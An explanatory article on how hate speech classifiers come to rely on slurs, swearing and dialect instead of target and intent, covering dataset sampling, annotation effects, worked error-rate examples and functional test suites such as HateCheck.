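# Spurious Style Cues in Hate Speech Classifiers, and Whether Causal or Counterfactual Training Removes Them

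## What hate speech classifiers decide and which cues they read

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely it is that a piece of text, usually a social media post or comment, attacks people because of their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Platforms use them because users post far more than human moderators can read, and researchers use them to measure how much hate circulates online. A persistent fault is that many classifiers respond more to how a post sounds (its slurs, swearing and hostile tone) than to whom it attacks and why.

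### From post to decision

A hate speech classifier normally receives only the text of a post, without the author's identity or the surrounding conversation, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The platform's operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every post that scores above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, mentions several possible responses: deletion, age barriers, temporary holds, and referral to a human when a score falls close to the threshold.

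Some services return several scores for each post. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Perspective API's separate scores for toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Researchers have used Perspective heavily, but its owner, Google's Jigsaw unit, is now retiring it. Newer systems have a similar interface but use a language model to produce the score. ShieldGemma, one of the models audited in Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), is a Google model that takes a post and a written policy and outputs the probability that the post breaks the policy. Chance and Chang count any probability above 0.5 as a violation.

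In a trained classifier nobody writes the rule that turns words into a score. Developers collect posts, have people label each one, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels as well as possible on average. This is ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the function *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

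where *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* training posts, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the annotators labelled it hateful and 0 if they did not, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A hateful post then costs 0.11 if it scores 0.9, and 2.30 if it scores 0.1.

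The training loss does not depend on why a post received its label. If a swear word helps predict the label, giving it weight lowers the average loss, so training will tend to do so. This holds for both simple and complex models. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) used logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each feature, mostly single words and two- and three-word sequences. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) started with RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on labelled tweets. Neither team specified which words should matter.

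### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Three labels with different meanings recur in this field. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Offensive language is language that people find insulting or vulgar, whether or not it attacks a group. Toxicity is the loosest label. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

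Researchers usually treat hate speech as a subset of toxic language. An obscene insult to a referee, for example, is offensive and toxic but is not hate speech. This convention works poorly if toxicity is defined by rudeness, because hate speech can be polite. A courteous proposal to take the vote away from an ethnic group is hate speech under most definitions.

Datasets often merge these labels anyway. Davidson and colleagues kept them apart. They asked annotators to sort 24,802 tweets, all containing terms from a lexicon of hate words, into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. Annotators put 5% in the hate class and 76% in the offensive class. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer later pooled this dataset with fifteen others in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) and folded "offensive" into "hate". After that, 83% of the same tweets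 counted as hate, though the original annotators had judged only about one in sixteen of those to be hate speech. Dang and colleagues call the merger a simplification and warn that it may inflate apparent recall on some datasets. Zhou and colleagues also merged labels in another collection of tweets, combining "abusive" and "hateful" into a single toxic class of 32,000 posts, against 54,000 non-toxic ones.

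The motive for using yes/no labels is mostly practical, since datasets with different labels are hard to combine and nearly all of them can supply a yes/no label. MetaHate, a collection of 36 datasets, uses hate/non-hate labels to match the majority of existing datasets and for ease of use, according to *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025). The labels are often poorly defined. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 came with no definition. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared six datasets and found that they defined equivalent concepts differently, which left most of the data incompatible.

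For a classifier trained on a merged label, swearing is often good evidence for the right answer. This becomes a problem when someone treats the classifier's output as a judgment of whether the text is hateful.

### Target, intent and style

Whether a post is hateful depends largely on its target and its intent. The target is the person or group the post is aimed at. The intent is what the writer is trying to do, such as degrade the target, report someone else's words or joke with a friend. Style is the wording that conveys the target and intent, including slurs, insults, tone and dialect. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) draw roughly the same three-way distinction in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, but use "motivation" in place of intent.

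Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, rather than attacks on concepts or institutions. It permits slurs in posts that condemn or report them, and in self-referential or empowering uses, provided the speaker's intention is clear. Short texts often leave that intention unclear.

A post can be hateful or harmless, and polite or impolite, which gives four kinds of post. "Polite" means free of slurs, swearing and open hostility. "Harmless" means only that the post is not hateful, so some readers may still dislike it. The polite hateful example below comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the other three come from Röttger and colleagues, with one template filled in.

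| Kind of post | Example | Correct label | Label from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with slurs | "You are just a [slur] to me." | Hateful | Hateful |
| Hateful, polite | "Need a woman so that chores can be taken care of..." | Hateful | Harmless |
| Harmless, with slurs or swearing | "F*cking hell, what a day" | Harmless | Hateful |
| Harmless, polite | "I live with two Muslims." | Harmless | Harmless |

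A classifier that responded only to style would correctly label the slur-laden attack and the remark about housemates, but it would mislabel polite hate and harmless swearing. It would still score very well on a test set made up mainly of crude attacks and bland chatter.

Some harmless posts with rough wording quote hate speech to object to it, as in a HateCheck sentence that repeats a claim that a group "are scum" and calls such statements deeply hurtful. Others quote rap lyrics or contain swearing among friends. In reclaimed use, members of a group apply a slur to themselves or each other to express pride or closeness.

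Real classifiers handle some of these forms better than others. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Perspective correctly labeled as non-hateful 98% of sentences with harmless swearing, but only 28% of those with reclaimed slurs and 16% of those that quoted hate to denounce it. So the style-only classifier in the table exaggerates real classifiers' errors, at least on plain swearing.

The correct label is also least certain for reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even members of the targeted group disagreed about what posts meant, and the texts often gave little sign of who was speaking.

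### Style cues and identity terms

"I live with two Muslims" contains no style cue, but it does contain an identity term, a word that names a social group without insulting it. Classifiers can also rely on identity terms, and much of the published evidence on classifiers' faults concerns these words. That evidence does not automatically apply to slurs and swearing, because an identity term can indicate the target of a post, which a swear word usually does not.

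Zhou and colleagues sorted trigger words into neutral identity mentions such as "gay" or "Muslim", slurs and similar group labels, and swear words tied to no group. For each kind, they computed how strongly its presence correlated with the toxic label and how often their classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets containing it.

| Kind of word | Correlation with the toxic label | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
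|---|---|---|
| Neutral identity terms | 0.04 | 10% |
| Slurs and similar group labels | 0.26 | 86% |
| Swear words | 0.67 | 65% |

The figure for slurs is unreliable. The published rates are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test set had only about 14 harmless tweets containing slurs. The contrast between identity terms and swear words rests on far more data, and in this dataset, at least, style was the larger problem.

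A classifier can handle swearing well and still misjudge sentences that contain identity terms. One of the two models that Röttger and colleagues trained for their tests correctly classified 99% of sentences with harmless swearing as non-hateful, but only 21% of neutral sentences that named a protected group. Evidence that this model relies on identity terms would therefore not show that it relies on swearing.

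The same mistake is easy to make with Hartmann and colleagues' study. Their main finding is that commercial services rely on identity terms. To test this, they swapped the name of a marginalised group for that of a dominant one and recorded the change in score, which leaves the sentence's style unchanged. Their separate analysis of individual words is relevant to style. On one dataset, the words that contributed most to Perspective's wrong flags included "gay", an identity term, and the insults "loser" and "coward".

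### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. The counts below are invented, but they follow the pattern of a classifier that relies heavily on style.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged | Passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with slurs | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Hateful, polite | 40 | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| Harmless, with slurs or swearing | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
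| Harmless, polite | 800 | 20 | 780 | 97.5% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 87% |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- False positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- False negative rate, the share of hateful posts that it misses: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are in fact hateful: 60 of 150, or 40%.
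- Recall, the share of hateful posts that it catches: 60 of 100, or 60%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): 0.48 for the hateful class.
- Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of both classes. The harmless class has an F1 of 0.93, so macro-F1 is 0.70.
- Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of posts the classifier handles worst: 15%, for polite hate.

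Overall accuracy is the least informative metric here, because a program that flagged nothing would reach 90% and beat this classifier. Macro-F1 is better because it weights the small hateful class and the large harmless class equally, but it still combines crude and polite hate. Only worst-group accuracy shows the failure on polite hate, and computing it requires knowing which group each post belongs to.

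Davidson and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. Their best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51.

Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. In tests that Hartmann and colleagues ran in 2024, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a dataset of short and explicit posts, it missed 21% of the hateful posts and flagged 42% of the harmless ones. The threshold accounts for some of the misses on ToxiGen. A randomly chosen hateful post there outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so many of the missed posts had relatively high scores that still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught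 more of them, but it would also have wrongly flagged even more posts like those in HateXplain.

Missed hate can drive members of the targeted group off a platform, as Hartmann and colleagues note, and it leaves those who stay exposed. Wrong flags silence speakers, often from the groups that moderation is meant to protect: people who reclaim a slur, answer hate by quoting it, or write in African American English. Zhou and colleagues ran their classifier on tweets by users who had stated their race, and it flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so treating that gap as error assumes that both groups write toxic tweets at the same rate.

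## How slurs and hostile tone come to predict the label

### Collecting the posts

Hate speech is so rare that a random sample of posts makes a poor training set. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, even though the definition included attacks on political groups. At that rate, a developer who wanted 5,000 hateful tweets would need annotators to read about 700,000.

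Dataset developers search where they expect to find hate, and the easiest way is by keyword. Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, 73 used keyword sampling. Others took posts from selected pages or users. Seven used the scores of an existing model, in some cases Perspective, so whatever cues that model relied on also shaped the new training set.

Most studies tracing the effects of these choices date from 2017 to 2021. Their classifiers are obsolete, but their data is still in use. For example, Dang and colleagues' 2026 collection includes the tweets that Davidson and colleagues gathered in 2017.

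Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, an online lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets), and drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those containing a lexicon term. Of these, 5% were labeled hateful, 76% offensive, and 16.6% neither.

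Every tweet in the sample contains a lexicon term, so the label is predicted by which term a tweet contains, not by the mere presence of one. The tweets that the classifier most confidently called harmless entered the sample through words like "charlie" and "bird", which people seldom use hatefully. Those it most confidently called hateful tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs. Hate that used none of the listed words could not enter the sample, so the classifier had little chance to learn to recognize politely worded hate. It labeled as harmless a tweet asserting that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. Davidson and colleagues recommended finding hateful training data that does not depend on particular keywords.

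For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) recorded Twitter's public stream for eleven days in 2017, filtered out spam, retweets and non-English tweets, and selected 80,000 tweets. They drew seven-eighths of these at random. The rest were a "boosted" sample, in which every tweet had a strongly negative sentiment score and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. Of the crowdworkers' judgments, 59% were "normal", 22.5% "spam", 11% "abusive" and 7.5% "hateful".

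The boosting rule nearly defines rough style, since it selects tweets that have a hostile tone and contain a slur or swear word. Boosted tweets also supplied far more than their share of the toxic examples. When Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones, almost half of all annotations were abusive or hateful, but abusive and hateful tweets from the random half made up only about 4%. Many of the dataset's toxic tweets therefore contain both style cues because the sampling rule required them.

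Searching by topic instead of by slur has a different effect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets, treating all kinds of abuse as one class. They roughly measured explicitness by counting the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. They then trained and tested the same simple classifier on each dataset.

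| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abusive posts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Mixed | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Mixed | Topic-driven | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Topic-driven | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
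| Kumar | Facebook | Topic-driven | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The topic-driven datasets contain more implicit abuse, but their search terms made some topic words predict the label. The ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the Founta data were all swear words, slurs or insults, whereas those in the Waseem data included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", because the collection contained many sexist remarks about women in sports broadcasting. Wiegand and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the Waseem data on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. A keyword search can therefore turn almost any word into a spurious cue, including slurs when the search favours them.

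It is less clear why explicit abuse dominates the samples closest to random. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that it may be the most common kind of abuse on social media, or that annotators may notice it more easily. If the first explanation is right, the link between slurs and abuse partly reflects what people post on the platforms, and better sampling would not remove it.

Collections that pool many datasets inherit all of these choices. In MetaHate, 20.6% of 1.2 million comments are labeled as hate, about thirty times the share in HateDay's random tweets. Chapagain et al. found swear words, slurs and "idiot" among the frequent terms in MetaHate's hate class.

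Tonneau and colleagues tested public classifiers, Perspective and two prompted language models on academic datasets and random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because hate is rare in random tweets, and even a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts. The false alarms are better evidence about style. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample of 20,000 were offensive but not hateful.

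### Labelling without the speaker

Annotators usually see little besides the text of a post. Zhou and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta tweets saw no profile and no earlier messages. They also worked from a definition of abusive language that mentioned profanity and covered language that merely showed "intense emotion". Under that definition, "F*cking hell, what a day" could count as abusive. Some of the correlation between swearing and this label therefore comes from the instructions rather than from annotator error.

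Davidson and colleagues gave the opposite instruction, telling workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Some workers apparently reacted to the words anyway. They gave the hate speech label to a tweet that objected to a slur by asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", and to another that called curiosity a b*tch. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the workers had skimmed the tweets.

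Dialect is a subtler cue than a slur. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, though many do not use it or use it only in some settings. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective at the time scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, though AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless.

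Sap and colleagues first estimated how likely each tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets was to be AAE, using a word-based model that earlier researchers had fitted to 60 million geotagged tweets and census data. The estimate correlated with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the Founta data (0.35), but much more weakly with the hate labels (−0.06 and 0.14). The annotators had mostly judged AAE to be rude rather than hateful, and merging the labels removes that distinction.

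They then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. In the table, "White-aligned English" is the dialect model's category for wording typical of white users.

| Training data | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Wrongly called neither hateful nor offensive | 1.1% | 7.9% |
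| Founta | Wrongly called normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too many nontoxic AAE tweets and missed too many toxic tweets in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy hid this because, on the Davidson data, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned tweets (87.5%). For both AAE figures to hold, at most about one AAE tweet in eight can have had a label other than "offensive", so a classifier could score well by calling nearly all of them offensive.

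The gap persisted on a separate corpus of 56 million tweets, where the classifier trained on the Davidson data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On tweets by people who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Neither corpus has toxicity labels, so these gaps may not be entirely due to classifier error. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found a gap in the same direction with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

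Sap and colleagues tested whether not knowing who wrote a tweet affected the labels, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a hint of the author's race. A third group was asked directly to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, saying whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The figures below are the "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

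| What workers knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on personal offence. The tweets were identical across groups, so the change came from what workers believed about the speaker. It is harder to say whether the new answers were better, because about 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Most of the "yes" answers also remained when workers had the extra information. The experiment supports the claim that missing context inflates the labels on AAE, but it does not show that missing context explains the whole correlation.

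Annotators' own attitudes also affect the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts that were vulgar, written in AAE or anti-Black, but never more than one of these. More conservative participants tended to rate the vulgar and AAE posts as more toxic. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts, which contained no swearing, as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Annotators with both tendencies would strengthen the link between style and label by overrating the toxicity of harmless vulgar or AAE posts and underrating that of politely worded racism.

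Most datasets can't be checked for this, because 78 of the 135 in Wang and colleagues' survey don't report annotator demographics. Founta and colleagues reported that 48% of their annotators were from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States, so many of the people judging English slang were probably not native speakers.

### What changes when annotators see more

Showing annotators the conversation around a post can change labels considerably. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP? (2021)*, the share of 8,000 tweets from the Founta data labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when annotators also saw the preceding text, according to the summary in *Graphically Speaking* (2025). But the same summary describes a study of 250 Wikipedia comments in which context changed only 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context led annotators to label some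 apparently benign posts about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, but shifted labels for posts about other groups towards non-toxic. The net effect of context probably depends on whether a dataset contains more harmless posts that sound rough or more toxic posts that sound polite.

Information about the speaker is at best a partial remedy, because it removes one source of confusion but leaves most of the disagreement about reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators whether they would report each post containing a slur if its author belonged to the targeted group, and again if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an outsider. However, agreement among annotators was low in both cases, at 0.18 for an in-group author and 0.15 for an outsider.

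Some new datasets apply these lessons. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, annotators judge whether the author belongs to the group in question. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) also changes the sampling, including only posts that pass on a first reading as a policy concern, a cultural comment or a factual claim. Annotators rate the harm on a five-point scale, explain the rating in at least 50 words and say how relevant their own experience felt. A slur can hardly predict the label in such a corpus. But because the corpus concentrates on the hardest cases, it cannot show how common polite hate is or how a classifier would perform on ordinary posts.

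### Differences between platforms

Moderation rules affect which slurs stay online long enough for researchers to collect them, and these rules change. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that Meta and X have revised their policies on transphobic speech. The groups that users target most often also differ.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a lightly moderated social network) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose makers had not relied on keyword searches alone. Hateful posts made up about 8% of the Reddit data, 5% of Twitter, 7% of Gab and 11% of Stormfront. On Stormfront, the words most associated with hate were mainly about race, and most were ordinary, such as "white", "blacks" and "race". On Gab, religious terms such as "jews" and "islam" were prominent. Twitter's list had more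 to do with style. It included "idiot", "ass" and part of a reclaimed slur, along with accidental associations such as "RT", the retweet marker.

The source of the comments can affect a classifier's score more than the sampling method does. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, repeated Wiegand and colleagues' comparison while holding the source fixed. On Wikipedia comments, their classifier had an F1 of 66 for the abusive class with boosted random sampling and 52 with topic-driven sampling. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, the figures were 34 and 29. Some of the apparent sampling effect across the six datasets in the earlier table may therefore come from differences between Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook.

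Pooling posts from several platforms can make a style cue predict the label even if it doesn't on any one platform. Suppose that forum A has 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, and that slurs appear in 60% of its hateful posts and 60% of its harmless ones. Forum B also has 1,000 posts, of which 10% are hateful, and slurs appear in 10% of each kind. Within either forum, posts with slurs are no more likely to be hateful than posts without them. In the pooled data, 310 of the 700 posts with slurs are hateful (44%), against 290 of the 1,300 without (22%). A classifier trained on the pool would learn that a slur doubles the chance of hate, though a slur only indicates that the post probably came from forum A, where hate is more common.

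### Why training settles on the slur

The training data already links rough wording to the label, so a classifier can gain accuracy by relying on that wording. In an invented set of 1,000 training posts, 400 contain a slur, and annotators have labelled 340 of these hateful, along with 60 of the other 600. A classifier that flags only the posts with slurs would correctly label 340 hateful posts and 540 harmless ones, an accuracy of 88%.

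In a community whose members often reclaim the slur, only 80 of the 400 posts containing it might be hateful. If the other 600 posts are as before, the rule now labels 80 + 540 = 620 of the 1,000 posts correctly.

| Measure | Training data | New community |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 62% |
| Precision | 85% | 20% |
| Recall | 85% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 37% |

In the new community, a program that flagged nothing would be 86% accurate.

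Ordinary training adopts the rule because it lowers the training loss. A classifier with no information about the posts does best by scoring each one 0.4, the overall share of hate, for an average loss of 0.67. A classifier that can detect only the slur will score posts with the slur 0.85 and the others 0.10, which cuts the average loss by almost half, to 0.36. In the new community, the same scores give a loss of 0.82, which is worse than the 0.69 from scoring every post 0.5.

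About 70% of the remaining training loss comes from 120 posts, the 60 harmless ones with slurs and the 60 hateful ones without. To get these right, a classifier has to distinguish quotation from attack and friends from strangers, and recognise politely worded stereotypes. Unlike a slur, which looks the same every time, the evidence for target and intent takes a different form in almost every post, so learning any one form reduces the loss only slightly.

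Pretrained language models start with more knowledge of these distinctions, but they can still favour the easy cue. In the third of the training examples that were easiest for Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa model, the correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.77, compared with 0.67 in the full data. In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (Yang, 2024), however, swear words were characteristic of posts that annotators called hateful and the classifier did not, so the tendency is not universal.

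Wiegand and colleagues' cross-dataset tests include a real case like the invented example. Their classifier trained on the Waseem data had a macro-F1 of 80.5 on that dataset, but between 53 and 62 on the other five. Classifiers trained on the Founta and Kaggle data scored about 85 on each other's posts, and Wiegand and colleagues concluded that bias affected these datasets less. But about three-quarters of the abusive posts in each dataset contain an abusive word, so a classifier that had learned little more than to flag abusive words could also transfer well between them.

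## How to test whether a classifier relies on style

### Why test accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually set aside a random share of their labelled posts before training and measure accuracy on those. This can detect whether a classifier has memorised its training posts, but not whether it relies on style. The held-back posts have the same search terms, platforms and annotators as the training posts, so slurs predict the label equally well in both sets.

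Suppose the held-out posts have the same make-up as the invented training set of 1,000 posts above. One classifier flags all posts that contain a slur, and only those. Another does not rely on slurs but misclassifies 12% of each kind of post.

| Kind of post | Posts | Errors if it flags only slurs | Errors if it ignores slurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 340 | 0 | 41 |
| Harmless, with a slur | 60 | 60 | 7 |
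| Hateful, without a slur | 60 | 60 | 7 |
| Harmless, without a slur | 540 | 0 | 65 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |

Both classifiers are 88% accurate on the original data. In the community that reclaims the slur, the slur-flagging classifier drops to 62% and the other stays at 88%, a difference that can't be predicted from the original accuracy. To tell them apart, a tester needs either many posts from the two middle rows or a way to change a post's wording and see whether the score changes.

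### Functional test suites

HateCheck takes its approach from software testing, in which engineers check each function of a program separately. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed people at civil society organisations, and listed 29 functions that a hate speech classifier should perform. They then wrote 3,728 short, unambiguous sentences to test each function, 2,563 of them hateful and 1,165 harmless. Many come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups.

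The test sentences break the usual link between style and label. The hateful ones include attacks with no slur or swear word, some of which only imply contempt. The harmless ones include swearing, reclaimed slurs, words that can be slurs but are used in an innocent sense, and counter-speech that denounces hate, with or without quoting it. The tester reports accuracy separately for each function, so that a failure on reclaimed slurs is visible even if the classifier does well on open threats.

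In the original tests, Perspective misclassified most reclaimed slurs and most denounced quotations. Five years later, language models that followed a written definition of hate speech made similar errors. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives the error rates of three such models, averaged over several definitions.

| HateCheck function | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
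| Hate quoted and denounced | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Hate denounced without quotation | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 71% | under 24% | 48% |
| Harmless swearing | 6% | under 24% | 26% |
| Implied hate | under 6% | 42% | 29% |

A single average would hide how Llama-3's errors vary by type of sentence. It lets most harmless swearing pass and catches nearly all implied hate, so it doesn't behave like a simple detector of rough style. But it also flags almost every sentence that quotes hate to object to it.

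The newest models do far better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four Chinese commercial models on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to denounce it, so it classified 84% of them correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020.

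A classifier can still fail completely on one function while scoring well overall. HateCheck has 81 cases of reclaimed slurs. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, about the same as the best of the four models. Wang and Song found that 8 of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged contained reclaimed slurs.

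Overall scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to style. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) report a HateCheck macro-F1 of 0.84 for Meta's Llama Guard, 0.80 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.49 for ShieldGemma. They attribute ShieldGemma's low score to the prompt. When they gave it several policies at once, its probabilities stayed below 0.3, even for text that violated those policies. Researchers also use HateCheck to compare training methods. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found that adding edited posts to the training data raised the macro-F1 of a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, from 0.67 to 0.88.

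A classifier can fail a case without misreading the sentence. MiniMax's explanation for flagging one denounced quotation identified the derogatory phrase as a quotation but still treated it as objectionable. If that explanation reflects how the model decided (and such explanations often don't), the model took the context into account but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. All four models in Wang and Song's study got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these 24 cases as not hateful because they attack no protected group, so a model that treats all abuse as hate will fail them even if it interprets the sentences correctly.

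HateCheck is also limited by its short, tidy sentences, which *GPT-HateCheck*, a suite of machine-written replacements, criticises as generic and too simple to resemble real posts. The machine-written sentences may be no harder to classify. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service averaged a macro-F1 of 0.92 on GPT-HateCheck but only 0.74 and 0.77 on the posts that Machlovi and colleagues pooled from ten human-labelled datasets. Some of that gap probably comes from the labels in the pooled data, where a tweet that only reports tear gas at a protest is labelled "unsafe". Newer models may also have been trained on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public since 2020.

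Test suites outside English lack the most useful cases for testing slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms, since most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), which has tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, leaves them out for the same reason. The best model it tested, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 between 80 and 89 depending on the language. Before any extra training, models did worst on the two counter-speech functions and also did poorly on negated hate, where a sentence contains a hateful phrase and denies it.

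### Error rates on harmless posts that contain a cue

Testing on real posts avoids the artificiality of templates. The tester collects posts that annotators judged harmless and compares the classifier's false positive rate on those that contain a particular cue with its rate on those that don't. In the invented sample of 1,000 posts used earlier to illustrate error rates, the classifier flagged 70% of harmless posts with slurs or swearing and 2.5% of the others. Both groups have the same label, but they may differ in more than the cue, so the cue may not explain the whole gap.

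A low false positive rate can mean that the classifier flags very little. Sen and colleagues tested classifiers on 865 harmless and 625 hateful tweets that contained identity terms. After ordinary training, a logistic regression model flagged 12% of the harmless tweets, while BERT flagged 36%. But the logistic regression model also missed 93% of the hateful tweets, and BERT missed 44%. A test therefore needs to report both false positive and false negative rates. When testing for reliance on style, the hateful posts that matter most are those without any slur or swear word.

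Estimates for rare cues are unstable. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 86% for slurs is based on only about 14 tweets, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 98%. Labels that mark posts as harmless can also be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of posts that commercial services had apparently flagged in error. They judged 13% of those flagged by Perspective to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%.

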